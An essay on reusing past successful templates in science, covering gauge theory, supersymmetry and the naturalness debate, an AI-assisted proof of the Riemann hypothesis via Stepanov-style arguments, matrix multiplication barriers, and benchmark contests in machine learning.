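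In 1967 and 1968 Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam used the mechanism in a theory that joined electromagnetism to the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. Jeanty and Lee (2026), in *Rare and Experimentally Challenging Supersymmetry Signatures*, note that theorists correctly predicted masses near 100 GeV for the W and Z, the particles that carry the weak force, long before experimenters found them in 1983. (Physicists measure particle masses in GeV. A proton's mass is just under 1 GeV, and a TeV is 1,000 GeV.) Experimenters found the Higgs boson in 2012, with a mass of 125 GeV, at the Large Hadron Collider of the European laboratory CERN.

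Yang and Mills had the right mathematics but applied it to the wrong property, and physicists took nearly 20 years to find the right one. A Yang–Mills theory does describe the strong force, which binds quarks into protons and neutrons, but it rotates a property of quarks called colour. The force's carriers have no mass, but they never travel freely, so Pauli's objection doesn't apply. In an interview for Web of Stories, Murray Gell-Mann recalls assuming that some version of Yang–Mills theory would work for both the weak and the strong force, and having growing trouble with that assumption until colour came along.

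Physicists confirmed the charm quark much faster. In the 1960s they knew of three quarks, called up, down and strange. A theory with only these three implied that particles called kaons should decay in certain ways far more often than they do. In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani proposed a fourth quark, charm, whose contribution to these decays would have the opposite sign to the up quark's. If the two quarks had equal masses, their contributions would cancel completely, so the size of the remainder indicates how heavy charm is.

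In 1974 Mary K. Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used the mass difference between two kinds of neutral kaon, about seven parts in a million billion, to estimate the charm quark's mass at roughly 1.5 GeV. That November, two laboratories announced a 3.1 GeV particle made of a charm quark and its antiparticle.

### SU(5) and the lifetime of the proton

The Standard Model has three gauge symmetries, SU(3), SU(2) and U(1). In 1974 Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow looked for a single symmetry that contains all three, and the smallest that works is SU(5). They proposed that the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces are one force at high energies, just as the weak and electromagnetic forces are parts of one theory. Gross (1992), in *Gauge Theory*, presents the history as a single line from Maxwell through Yang and Mills to the Standard Model and then to the attempts at unification.

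SU(5) explains why the charges of the electron and the proton balance exactly. One of its families contains the electron, the neutrino and the down antiquark in three colours, and the charges in a family must add up to zero. If the antiquark has charge q, then 3q − 1 + 0 = 0, so q is 1/3 and the down quark's charge is −1/3. Similar sums give the up quark a charge of 2/3, so a proton, which is made of two up quarks and a down quark, has a charge of exactly +1.

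Unlike Einstein's unified field theory, SU(5) also gave experimenters something to measure. Members of the same family can turn into one another, so a quark can become an electron or its antiparticle, the positron. A proton should therefore eventually decay, usually into a positron and a neutral pion. The proton's lifetime grows as M⁴, where M is the mass of the particles that cause the decay. Theorists estimated M from the energy at which the three forces seemed to reach equal strength. By the early 1980s their calculations gave lifetimes between about 10²⁹ and 10³¹ years.

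Nobody can wait that long, but experimenters can watch many protons at once. In 1983 a detector in an Ohio salt mine put the lifetime for this decay above 6 × 10³¹ years, which ruled out the simplest SU(5) theory. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan has since tested much longer lifetimes with a tank of 50,000 tonnes of pure water. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) uses 401 kiloton-years of its data, equivalent to watching about 10³⁵ protons for a year. If the lifetime were 10³¹ years, more than 10,000 protons would have decayed in that time. The search covered two types of decay that produce a pair of pions and found one candidate for each, about what stray neutrinos would produce. For the decay that SU(5) favours, Super-Kamiokande's 2020 lower limit on the lifetime is 2.4 × 10³⁴ years. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026), which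 covers decays that leave an invisible particle behind, also reports no signal.

This failure was useful because the theory predicted a specific proton lifetime, which experimenters ruled out within nine years. The detectors also led to an unplanned discovery. In 1998, Super-Kamiokande found evidence that neutrinos have mass, which the original Standard Model did not include.

Theorists kept the idea of unification and changed the details. Some later versions make M about 20 times larger, which lengthens the lifetime by a factor of 20⁴, or 160,000, and makes this decay too rare to detect for now. *Natural Dark Matter in Generalized No-scale F-SU(5) at the HL-LHC* (2026) develops a variant called flipped SU(5) and describes the result as a "1980s reunion". Its proposed dark matter particle is at least within reach of an experiment already running.

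### Naturalness and supersymmetry

Suppose a theory gives some quantity as the difference between two unrelated numbers, 1,000,004 and 1,000,000. The answer is 4, but if the first number were 0.01% larger, it would be about 104. A physicist who measured 4 would suspect that the two numbers were related after all. Physicists call a theory *natural* if it doesn't depend on close cancellations between unrelated numbers.

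The mass of the Higgs boson seems to depend on a very close cancellation. Its square is the sum of a starting value and corrections from the other particles the Higgs interacts with, and the corrections grow with the energy at which new physics appears. Jeanty and Lee give the usual estimate. If nothing new appears until about 10¹⁸ GeV, where the quantum effects of gravity become important, the squared mass should be around 10³⁶ GeV², but the measured value is about 10⁴ GeV². The starting value and the corrections would then have to cancel to one part in 10³².

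*Supersymmetry* would supply the missing relation. Particles come in two classes, bosons such as the photon and fermions such as the electron, and they contribute to the Higgs mass with opposite signs. Supersymmetry gives each known particle a *superpartner* from the other class, so the two contributions cancel. The charm quark had cancelled the contribution of the up quark in much the same way. If superpartners had the same masses as the known particles, experimenters would already have found them, so they must be heavier, which makes the cancellation incomplete. The remainder grows with the square of their masses. By the same rough estimate, superpartners at 1 TeV would still require a cancellation to one part in 100, and superpartners at 10 TeV would require one part in 10,000.

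Charm also served as a precedent for where to look. Jeanty and Lee observe that charm and another particle, the rho meson, each appeared at about ten times the energy scale of the physics that called for them. If the pattern held, the particles that explain the Higgs mass would appear near 1 TeV, which the Large Hadron Collider could reach. Supersymmetry was also attractive because it could provide a particle for dark matter, the unseen matter that helps hold galaxies together, and because it helped the three forces meet at one strength. Quigg (2025), in *Perspectives and Questions*, recalls optimists who said that eight minutes of running the collider would be enough to establish supersymmetry.

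The collider's last collisions before a four-year upgrade took place on 14 June 2026, and nobody has found a superpartner. These are typical limits:

| Hypothetical particle | Partner of | Highest mass ruled out | No limit if the lightest superpartner is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gluino | Gluon, which carries the strong force | 2.35 TeV | 1.55 TeV |
| Squark | One of the lighter quarks | 1.92 TeV | 0.9 TeV |
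| Top squark | Top quark | 1.26 TeV | 0.62 TeV |
| Chargino | W and charged Higgs particles | 1.12 TeV | 0.49 TeV |
| Slepton | Electron or muon | 0.7 TeV | 0.41 TeV |

The chargino figures are from the CMS Collaboration (2026), *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production in final states*, and the others are from *Impact of quark flavor violating SUSY on h(125) decays* (2025). The last column matters because most searches look for energy that seems to vanish when the lightest superpartner escapes undetected. If that particle is nearly as heavy as the one that decays into it, the decay leaves little energy for the detector to register.

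The limits also assume simplified models with only a few new particles. *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (Sekmen, 2025) describes a broader test of about 500,000 versions of a supersymmetric theory with 19 adjustable parameters. One clear group of versions that the test did not rule out has charginos below 1 TeV that are only about 1 GeV heavier than the lightest superpartner.

More data will help, but perhaps not quickly. CERN's *Final collisions, new horizons* reports a total of 540 inverse femtobarns (a measure of the number of collisions) for each of the two main detectors, and the CMS search used only 138. But the collision energy has hardly risen since 2015. *Search for direct pair production of top squarks* (ATLAS Collaboration, 2026) added some of the newer data, and its limits in one channel improved by about 10%.

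Supersymmetry also needs repairs. Quigg lists several, including an extra rule to stop protons from decaying too fast. Supersymmetry also tends to bring back quark transitions that nobody observes, of the same kind that the charm quark was invented to suppress. Quigg thinks these problems show that physicists have not yet found the principles that would make supersymmetry work, not that it is wrong.

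Its supporters still have a serious argument. *The Landscape of Composite Higgs Models* (2026) accepts that elegance is no substitute for evidence, but cites calculations, more detailed and more forgiving than the rough estimate above, in which partners of the top quark at 2 to 5 TeV leave a cancellation of only about one part in 10. That would still be an enormous improvement on one part in 10³². According to the *Physics Briefing Book* (2025), written for Europe's planning of future colliders, the measured Higgs mass suggests that these partners are too heavy for the present machine but perhaps not for its successor. This may be true, but it shows how hard it is to tell when the idea has failed.

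### Hossenfelder's charge and the replies

Sabine Hossenfelder, a physicist and the best-known critic of her old field, thinks this failure was predictable. In IAI's *Physics isn't pretty*, she complains that particle physicists play by "the same rules as in 1973", by which she means relying on gauge symmetry, unifying the forces, and trusting naturalness and beauty. Over her career she has watched the expected masses of superpartners rise from a few GeV to a few TeV, always just beyond the latest experimental limits.

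In *When Beauty Gets in the Way of Science* (Nautilus, 2019), Sabine Hossenfelder objects to naturalness because nobody can say how much cancellation is too much. She takes this as a sign that an unnatural theory is merely ugly. In *The crisis in physics is not only about physics* (2019), she argues that experiments have become too expensive for physicists to test whatever hypothesis appeals to them. She recommends that they work on inconsistencies, which have led to breakthroughs before.

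The history fits her recommendation fairly well. Yang–Mills theory predicted massless carriers for a force that needed massive ones, and the three-quark theory predicted kaon decays that nobody saw. The case for the Higgs boson was stronger still. Without it, or something that did its job, the calculated probability of certain collisions between W particles would exceed 100% at around 1 TeV. Sanz (2023), in *Physics is about principles, not particles*, calls this the "no-lose theorem", since the collider was certain to find something. I think contradictions like these were essential to the earlier successes. The Higgs mass problem doesn't have one, because a cancellation to 32 digits is strange but doesn't contradict anything.

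Hossenfelder goes too far, though, when she treats naturalness as nothing but a taste for beauty. The same style of argument, applied to the kaon masses, implies that something new should appear below about 2 GeV, and the charm quark did. Physicists therefore had real precedents for the argument, though only a few. Her own remedy is also insufficient. An inconsistency gives researchers a problem to work on, but they still need a way to find out whether they have solved it. String theory, which replaces point-like particles with tiny strings, was meant to reconcile gravity with quantum theory. When a reader of her essay asked how her remedy differs from that motivation, she answered that the motivation was fine, but that nobody had shown that string theory solves the problem.

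Many physicists reply that the problems have become harder. Nicola Serra, a particle physicist at the University of Zurich, told Horizons that physicists already understand so much that any further step is difficult, and that uneven progress is normal. The physicist Alessandro Strumia gives a more specific reason in a comment on Peter Woit's *Why the foundations of physics have not progressed for 40 years*. Engineers still build colliders from electrons and electromagnetism, because the heavier particles discovered in them have been almost useless for building better colliders. Each step up in energy therefore needs a bigger and more expensive machine.

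Woit, another longstanding critic, accepts this but asks why theorists still train students in ideas that have failed. In the same discussion, the mathematician Peter Shor points out that Max Planck and Paul Dirac speculated just as freely in the early twentieth century, but experiments sorted their good speculations from the bad. Shor's point seems to me the best available explanation. Theorists could follow the same rules as before and get worse results because they had lost the experimental feedback that used to correct them.

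Quigg replies to the pessimists that "each negative search offers fresh guidance for theory". Hossenfelder disagrees, arguing that ruling out one direction doesn't help much when there are many others. Each is right about some theories. The simplest SU(5) theory predicted a narrow range of proton lifetimes, so a null result ruled it out. Supersymmetry in its general form has more than a hundred undetermined parameters, so a null result rules out only some versions of it.

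The collider has also found new particles, though not the kind that supersymmetry theorists wanted. Quigg counted 79 new hadrons, which are particles made of quarks, in October 2025, and CERN put the number at more than 85 in June 2026. Many of them don't have either of the two classic arrangements, a quark with an antiquark or a set of three quarks. They are real discoveries about how the strong force behaves, so it is wrong to say that the collider found nothing after 2012. But they consist of quarks that physicists already knew, so they don't address Hossenfelder's complaint about how theorists choose new laws.

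A new law could still turn up. Torbet (2026), in *‘Very, very exciting!’*, reports that the decays of a particle called the B meson don't seem to match the Standard Model. Similar anomalies have shrunk on closer study, as Horizons recounts, so caution is sensible. The upgraded collider, due to start in 2030, will test the Standard Model without anyone having to guess the right new particle. Lee (2026), in *The Large Hadron Collider Is Getting a Major Upgrade*, quotes a member of the ATLAS experiment who expects it to record about 180 million Higgs bosons, enough to reveal small departures from the predictions.

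### Does past success justify trust in untested theories?

In *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013), the philosopher Richard Dawid, who trained as a physicist, defends the theorists' confidence. He argues that three kinds of evidence can give physicists good reason to trust a theory before anyone can test it. Physicists may have searched hard for alternatives and found none. The theory may explain things it was not designed to explain. Earlier theories in the field with these merits may have succeeded when experimenters tested them. Dawid calls the third the *meta-inductive argument*, because it is an induction about theories instead of about nature. The Higgs boson is the obvious example, since most physicists believed in it for decades before anyone found it.

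If physicists fail to find an alternative to a theory, there may be none, or they may not have thought of it yet. Only their track record can suggest which is more likely.

But the record depends heavily on which theories count as the same kind. A simple rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates a success rate from a few cases as (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n trials. Counting the charm quark, the W and Z bosons together, the top quark and the Higgs boson gives four successes in four trials, for an estimate of 5/6, or 83%.

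A critic could add four failures:

- the simplest SU(5) theory
- superpartners light enough for the collider to have found by now
- *technicolor*, in which a new strong force does the job of the Higgs boson
- Geoffrey Chew's bootstrap programme of the 1960s, which tried to derive the strongly interacting particles from consistency alone (Shor's example of a speculation that did not work out).

The estimate falls to 5/10, or 50%. The critic could also count the four successes as one because they all belong to the Standard Model, which leaves one success in five trials and an estimate of 2/7, or 29%. These percentages show how much the answer depends on who draws up the list, and they are not serious forecasts.

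Dawid's defenders can reply that supersymmetry at collider energies doesn't belong on the list, because it always had rivals as an explanation of the Higgs mass. Excluding theories that had rivals is reasonable, but the rule has to apply to the successes as well. Technicolor was a serious rival to the Higgs boson for decades, so applying the rule strictly would also exclude the Higgs boson, the best example in favour of Dawid's argument.

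The date of the list matters too. Someone making it in 1960 would have counted Yang–Mills theory as a failure, because it had no application and faced an objection that seemed fatal. Supersymmetry or string theory could recover in the same way, so it would be a mistake to count every unconfirmed theory as wrong. A fair sample would include only theories that physicists chose before the results came in, with some record of how strongly they believed each one. The familiar examples come largely from textbooks, where theories are selected by how they turned out.

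Even a good record of prediction might not extend to string theory. The successful predictions concerned energies not far above those already explored, and experimenters tested them within months for charm and within five decades for the Higgs boson. The effects that would most clearly distinguish string theory probably appear near 10¹⁸ GeV, roughly a hundred trillion times the energy of the present collider, and physicists have no record of successful predictions across a gap that large.

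## How did a copied argument finally prove the Riemann hypothesis?

Mathematicians can check a finished proof without running an experiment, but they get much less feedback on an unfinished one, because a research programme can produce good theorems for decades without getting any closer to the one it was meant to prove. By the late 1940s, André Weil had proved a close analogue of the Riemann hypothesis, and over the next 70 years many of the best mathematicians tried to prove the original with an argument of the same shape. The proof that succeeded, in November 2026, copied the shape of a later, simpler proof of the same analogue.

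### The hypothesis and its smaller relative

The Riemann zeta function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler used a function like this, with real values of s, to prove that there are infinitely many primes. As Quanta Magazine (2022) explains, Bernhard Riemann let s be a complex number, which has a real and an imaginary part. The sum makes sense only when the real part is greater than 1, but the function can be extended smoothly to other values in exactly one way. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these the trivial zeros. In 1859 Riemann remarked that all the other zeros "very probably" have real part 1/2.

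The zeros matter because they control the primes. Let ψ(x) be the sum of log p over all powers of primes p up to x. Then

ψ(x) = x − Σ xᵖ/ρ + small terms, with ρ in place of the exponent p,

where ρ runs over the nontrivial zeros. A zero with real part β contributes a wave whose height grows like x to the power β. If every β is 1/2, the primes stray from their expected number by not much more than √x. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the standard estimate gives about 78,627. The error is 129, and the square root of a million is 1,000.

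The smaller version of the Riemann hypothesis concerns equations in a finite number system. For example, the curve y² = x³ + 3 can be studied using only remainders after division by 7, so x and y each range from 0 to 6. The nonzero squares are then 1, 2 and 4.

| x | x³ + 3 | Solutions for y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | None |
| 1, 2, 4 | 4 | 2 and 5 |
| 3, 5, 6 | 2 | 3 and 4 |

That makes 12 solutions. A reasonable guess would have been 7, since x³ + 3 should be a square about half the time and each nonzero square gives two values of y, so the error is 5. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that, for a curve of this kind and a prime p, the error is never more than 2√p, which here is about 5.29. *The Riemann Hypothesis (Part 3)* (2019) calls the square-root growth of this error "a baby version of the Riemann Hypothesis". It is the same statement applied to the curve's own zeta function, which is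 built from the number of solutions in larger and larger finite systems. The size of the error depends on where that function's zeros lie.

Weil extended the result to all curves. For a curve of *genus* g (the number of holes it has when drawn with complex numbers) over a number system with q elements, the error is at most 2g√q.

### What Weil had and the whole numbers lack

Weil turned the counting problem into geometry. Raising the coordinates of each point of a curve C to the power q gives a point of C. This *Frobenius map* leaves a point where it is exactly when its coordinates belong to the system with q elements. The surface C × C consists of pairs of points of C. The pairs (P, P) form one curve on it, and the pairs (P, Frobenius of P) form another. These two curves cross once for each point Weil wanted to count.

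Curves on a surface can't cross in arbitrary ways. Let N be the number of points, including any at infinity, and let t = q + 1 − N. The geometry of C × C implies that

2ga² + 2tab + 2gqb² ≥ 0

for all whole numbers a and b. A quadratic expression of this form can avoid negative values only if t² ≤ 4g²q, so t lies between −2g√q and 2g√q. That is the Riemann hypothesis for the curve. In the example, g is 1, q is 7 and N is 13 (the 12 solutions and one point at infinity), so t is −5. *A spectral theory of zeta functions of function fields* (2026) derives a related inequality without assuming anything about where the zeros lie, and shows that it can also come from the geometry of crossing curves.

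Weil also found that the original hypothesis is equivalent to an inequality of this kind, in which a certain quadratic expression built from the primes is never negative. But nobody had a surface that would explain why the inequality should hold. Polynomials with coefficients in a finite system can have two independent variables, which give a surface. The whole numbers have no finite system of constants beneath them, and the usual way of forming a product gives back only the whole numbers. They also lack a single Frobenius map. By the test used for the earlier cases, the target lacked the template's essential ingredient, and mathematicians knew this from the start.

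Mathematicians tried to build what was missing, an effort that *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) surveyed in February, nine months before the proof. Weil had compared the problem to the Rosetta stone, with the well-understood geometry of complex surfaces as the Greek, curves over finite fields as the middle text, and the whole numbers as the hieroglyphs. In the decades after Weil's proof, Alexander Grothendieck invented schemes, which treat all three as one-dimensional spaces, and étale cohomology, which extracts algebraic information from such spaces. Pierre Deligne used these tools in 1974 to extend Weil's theorem from curves to shapes of any dimension. Grothendieck also hoped for a theory of *motives* that would explain why several kinds of cohomology behave alike, but much of it is still conjectural.

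Alain Connes contributed a space on which the zeros appear like the dark lines in the spectrum of a star. His formula for that space was at first a conjecture equivalent to the general form of the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it would have been just as hard. In the 2026 survey he added a method that uses only a few of the smallest primes and gives the first 50 zeros with errors between about 10⁻⁵⁵ and 10⁻³. He proved that these approximate zeros lie exactly on Riemann's line, but he couldn't prove that they converge to the true zeros as he includes more primes. Connes warned that the hypothesis has more than 100 equivalent statements, which he called a "black hole" for people trying to prove it.

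Weil's work led to much of modern arithmetic geometry (Milne 2015), but it didn't produce the surface. Other mathematicians made more measurable progress with analysis. G. H. Hardy proved in 1914 that infinitely many zeros lie on the line, and Atle Selberg proved in 1942 that a positive share of them do. Later work raised the proven share to 1/3, then 2/5, then slightly more than 5/12.

In August 2026 Alpöge and Furman, using Anthropic's AI system Claude, raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line to slightly more than 2/3. In *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, Ye (2026) gives a new proof of that bound by combining methods from papers about 25 years old, and asks whether somebody could have done so at the time. OpenAI proved on 30 September that no zero has a real part greater than 7/8, according to *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann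 hypothesis* (2026). Human experts had worked through that proof by mid-October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

### Stepanov's proof

In 1969 Sergei Stepanov proved Weil's bound for many curves without using C × C, and Enrico Bombieri soon extended his method. Lichtman (2020) notes that the proof needs only elementary properties of polynomials and that mathematicians have shortened it to five pages.

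The argument rests on a fact from school algebra. A nonzero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting a zero of order m as m zeros. (A zero has order m if the polynomial and its first m − 1 derivatives are all zero there.) So if such a polynomial has a zero of order m at each of N points, then N is at most D/m.

We can try this on y² = x³ + 3 with remainders modulo 7. We want to bound the number of values of x for which f = x³ + 3 is a nonzero square.

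1. If f = y² and y is not 0, then f³ = y⁶ = 1, by Fermat's little theorem. So 1 − f³ vanishes at every x we want to count. Its degree is 9, which gives a bound of 9. That is useless, since x has only seven possible values.
2. The polynomial x⁷ − x vanishes at every x, also by Fermat's theorem.
3. Combine the two as R = 2f(1 − f³) + f′(x⁷ − x), where f′ = 3x² is the derivative of f. Both terms vanish at the points we want.
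4. Their slopes cancel there as well. The slope of the first term is −6f³f′, which equals f′, because f³ is 1 and −6 leaves the same remainder as 1. The slope of the second is −f′, because the derivative of x⁷ is 7x⁶, which is 0 modulo 7. So R has a zero of order at least 2 at each point.
5. R is not the zero polynomial, since its leading term is −2x¹². Its degree is 12, so there are at most 12/2 = 6 such values of x.

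The true number is six. Multiplying R out and reducing modulo 7 gives −2(x⁶ − 1)², which has a double zero at every x from 1 to 6 and no other zeros.

The recipe works this well in the small case by luck. For a general prime p, it gives a bound of 3(p + 1)/4, while the true number is close to p/2, so Stepanov needed zeros of much higher order. He wrote down a polynomial with many unknown coefficients. Requiring each derivative to vanish gave a set of linear equations in those coefficients. If there are more coefficients than equations, the equations must have a solution in which the coefficients aren't all zero. The difficult part is showing that the resulting polynomial isn't zero everywhere.

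Dividing the degree by m then gives a bound of roughly

p/2 + c(m + p/m),

where c depends on the degree of f but not on p. For a prime near 10,000, the quantity m + p/m is about 1,010 when m is 10 and about 200 when m is 100, and it rises again for larger m. The best order is therefore around √p, which leaves an error of around √p too. Applying the same argument to the values of x where f is not a square gives a bound in the other direction. Repeating it in larger and larger finite systems sharpens the constant to Weil's.

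Stepanov's proof also depends on differentiation, which the whole numbers lack. Because polynomials have derivatives, we can say that one vanishes twice at a point, but a number like 12 has no slope. This is still a smaller gap than a missing surface. In hindsight, Stepanov's proof was the better template for the whole numbers, because a mathematician needed only to find some other object to replace repeated zeros.

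### Alpöge, Claude and the chain

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had found a proof. He posted a four-page note and no paper, according to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026). The proof was code for Lean, a program that checks every logical step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) put the code at about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. By the next day Rubinstein had compiled all of it and run it through two independently written checkers without an error. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

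Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of Stepanov's. It uses a chain of *theta lifts* in place of repeated zeros. Automorphic forms are highly symmetric functions that carry information about whole numbers, and a theta lift turns a form with one group of symmetries into a form with another. In Alpöge's account, each lift serves the same purpose as raising the order of vanishing by one. Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts for a sum over the primes up to X. This matches the proportions of Stepanov's argument, where the best order was also about the square root of the size of the problem.

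They first tried part of the analogy in a toy setting where the theorem was already known. This gave a new proof of a theorem of Deligne that extends Weil's result. Alpöge compressed the proof into a footnote, and Zhang wrote it out properly two days later in *On an elementary proof of Weil II* (2026).

The same small curve shows the idea. Let t(x) be 1 if x³ + 3 is a nonzero square, −1 if it is not a square, and 0 if it is zero. The sum M of t(x) over all x is the error in the naive count, which is 6 − 1 = 5 for the system with seven elements. The aim is to show that M grows no faster than √q. Take n separate variables and look at the solutions of an equation whose main part is

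x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + … + xₙ₋₁xₙ.

Let N now stand for the sum of t(x₁)t(x₂)…t(xₙ) over those solutions. Then qN = Mⁿ + R, where R is a remainder.

Zhang bounds R with Fourier analysis. Each product in the chain links a variable to its neighbour, and summing over a variable is a Fourier transform, which increases a function's overall size by a factor of exactly √q. The whole chain therefore contributes a factor of about qⁿᐟ² instead of the worst-case qⁿ, and R is at most about q to the power (n + 3)/2. For geometric reasons, Mⁿ and qN can't cancel each other out, so Mⁿ must also be small. Taking the nth root shows that M grows no faster than q to the power 1/2 + 3/(2n). That exponent is 0.65 for a chain of 10 variables and 0.515 for a chain of 100, and it approaches 1/2 as the chain gets longer.

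The linking is essential because separate pairs of variables, x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ and so on, would give only half the saving, and the exponent would stop at 3/4. Zhang also points out that only the analytic core of the proof is elementary, since the step that rules out cancellation uses the cohomology that Grothendieck and Deligne developed.

Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October with a "Stepanov determinant", which at first gave the equivalent of zeros of order one. From 19 October, he and Claude tried to carry the finite-field chain over to automorphic forms, with theta functions on its links. On 20 October, they chose a particular sum over the primes to bound. Alpöge says he became confident once they had found a determinant with the equivalent of zeros of order two, because more lifts would then give higher orders. He had also recognised one of OpenAI's earlier arguments as Stepanov's method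 without the repeated zeros.

### What outsiders have confirmed

The history of the idea comes almost entirely from Alpöge's note. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that he was partly paraphrasing where the mathematics went beyond his expertise. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the code, matches steps in the timeline to files, but some matches are more certain than others. The comparison between lifts and repeated zeros is also Alpöge's.

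The overall structure of the proof has better outside support. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide linked to the Lean code, describes three stages:

1. Chains of about √x theta lifts, along with other tools, show that certain combinations of sums over primes never rise much above √x, throughout stretches of numbers that begin as far out as one likes.
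2. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would break that ceiling. If its real part were 0.6, its wave would reach a height of around 10¹² at x = 10²⁰, where the ceiling is around 10¹⁰. A ceiling without a floor is enough, because the wave would swing both ways.
3. The zeros are arranged symmetrically about the line, so if there are none to the right of it, there are none to the left.

People understand the last two stages much better than the first. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, 265 pages long in its second version, deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 statements, but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that also leaves the central arithmetic bound unproved. The Lean proof has neither gap. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, have already made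 it much shorter by rewriting it in about 76,000 lines.

The first stage also uses Galois representations attached to automorphic forms, which mathematicians construct with Grothendieck's cohomology. So the long attempt to copy Weil's geometry did provide some of the tools for the proof, even though no one found the surface for the whole numbers that its founders wanted.

In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador tried to measure how widely the proof ranges across mathematics by sorting the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields. The Riemann proof used the most fields, 12, and had the highest share of links between fields, 29%. These figures are rough because Zador is not a mathematician and used a program that sorted the steps by file name. He reports that Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March that such a problem would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection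 between areas. The proof seems to have needed a new connection but no new kind of mathematics.

Zador compares Claude's approach to the brute-force search of the chess computer Deep Blue. I don't think Alpöge's account supports that, because the analogy with an old proof narrowed the search, though it may still have been enormous. Alpöge chose the proof, identified the ingredient that the whole numbers lacked, and worked with Claude on a case where the answer was known before moving to the real one. Claude then found a replacement for the missing ingredient, using a breadth of technical knowledge that probably no single person has.

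### Matrix multiplication and the limits of refinement

A second problem solved in the same autumn had a different history. The method taught in schools for multiplying two n-by-n matrices (tables of numbers) takes about n³ arithmetic operations. Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969. In 1990 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published a method that lowered it further, to 2.3755. They started from one algebraic identity, multiplied it by itself many times, and extracted a large number of separate matrix multiplications from the result.

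For more than three decades, new records came from refining that method. The exponent fell to 2.3737 in 2010, 2.3729 in 2012, 2.3719 in 2022 and 2.3713 in 2024, a total improvement of 0.0042.

Theorists knew fairly early that this couldn't go on for long. In 2014, Andris Ambainis, Yuval Filmus and François Le Gall proved that the method as it then stood could never reach 2.3725, and that a wide class of variants could never reach 2.3078. Later researchers got slightly below 2.3725 by changing the analysis, but nobody came near 2.3078.

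In October 2026 OpenAI published a much faster method, and on 24 November it released a proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. This is less than 2.3078, so the method must lie outside the class that Ambainis, Filmus and Le Gall studied, which includes the kind of refinement that produced the small gains. It could still start from the same identity, because a later theorem by Josh Alman rules out only exponents below about 2.168 for methods that do.

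Barrier theorems like these give a field unusual and valuable feedback, because they show that a template is reaching its limits before anyone has a better one. Weil's followers had no comparable result to show them whether their surface existed. But a barrier theorem concerns methods and can't determine the right answer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2.

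## Why has copying past wins worked so well in machine learning?

Machine learning researchers, who build programs that learn from examples, have no barrier theorem that shows when a method is nearly exhausted. But they can usually find out within days or weeks whether a new program beats an old one. Since the late 1980s, they have made much of their progress by reusing a few patterns, such as holding public contests with a fixed way of scoring and training a network on a lot of general data before training it on a specific task. Since 2017, they have also reused a single network design, the transformer, which has spread from translation to almost every other area of the field.

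### The common task method

The contest began in speech recognition, when hardly anybody would fund the field. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its attraction for funders to that of schemes for turning water into gasoline, and US government money had largely disappeared by the mid-1970s. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how the money came back. In 1985 Allen Sears, a manager at the US military research agency DARPA, proposed that teams should compete to transcribe recordings they had never heard. Whoever got the most words right would win the grant, but everyone had to share their methods.

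Charles Wayne, also of DARPA, ran the first contest in 1987 with two programs. One, from Carnegie Mellon University, followed language rules written by experts. The other, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recorded speech which words most probably produced a series of sounds. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly, and the next year, with five more teams taking part, it beat the rule-based approach decisively. The number of correct words is a crude measure, since a wrong "the" counts as much as a wrong name, but using it settled a dispute that years of argument had left unresolved.

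This combination of shared data, a fixed score and open competition is called the *common task method*. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) traces many of its principles to Bill Highleyman's 1959 work on recognising handwritten characters. DARPA had the money and authority to make people use the method. One speech researcher complained that it was like being back in first grade, but people who had objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

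The best-known contest of this kind used ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. Competitors trained their programs on about 1.2 million images of 1,000 kinds of object, then labelled new images whose correct labels the organisers kept secret (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). A program could make five guesses for each image. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 6.7% in 2014.

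The 2012 winner, AlexNet, was a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units with adjustable connections. It finished about 10 percentage points ahead of its nearest rival, and by 2014 all the top entrants used similar networks. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to one Yann LeCun had built in 1989. The contest's most famous result was therefore a copy, but about 6,000 times as large, because graphics chips had made it practical to train 60 million adjustable numbers instead of 10,000.

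Neural networks had a poor reputation at the time. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the researchers interviewed in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), thinks that without benchmarks like ImageNet the field might have taken many more years to accept them, or might still not have accepted them.

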